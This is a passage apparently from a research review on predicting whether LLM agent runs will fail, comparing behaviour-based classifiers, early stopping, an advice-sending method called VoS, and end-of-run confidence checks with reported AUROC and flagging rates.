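Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found little early information about individual runs, even in programming tasks. They trained classifiers on observable behaviour, such as repetition, errors and message length, instead of token uncertainty. For three Llama 3 models, the AUROC after five turns was 0.686 across all runs but only 0.543 when comparing runs of the same task by the same model. The within-task AUROC was 0.653 after 20 turns, though fewer than half of the runs were still going. For a larger model, the within-task AUROC stayed at chance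 through turn 20.

They estimate that stopping runs early would help only with a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. VoS could improve results with weaker prediction because it sends the agent advice and lets the run continue, so a false alarm doesn't automatically turn a success into a failure.

For the research tasks, checking confidence at the end of a run worked better than checking it along the way. Li, Yu and colleagues compared an agent that paused to reflect whenever its confidence dropped with one that finished, checked its final confidence and started again if it was low. Restarting gave higher accuracy for both models on all three benchmarks, with a similar number of steps. Halfway through a run, a confidence threshold of 0.9 flagged 96 per cent of failures, but only 64 per cent of the flagged runs failed, barely above the overall failure rate of 62 per cent. At the end,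 the same threshold flagged 76 per cent of failures, and 88 per cent of the flagged runs failed.
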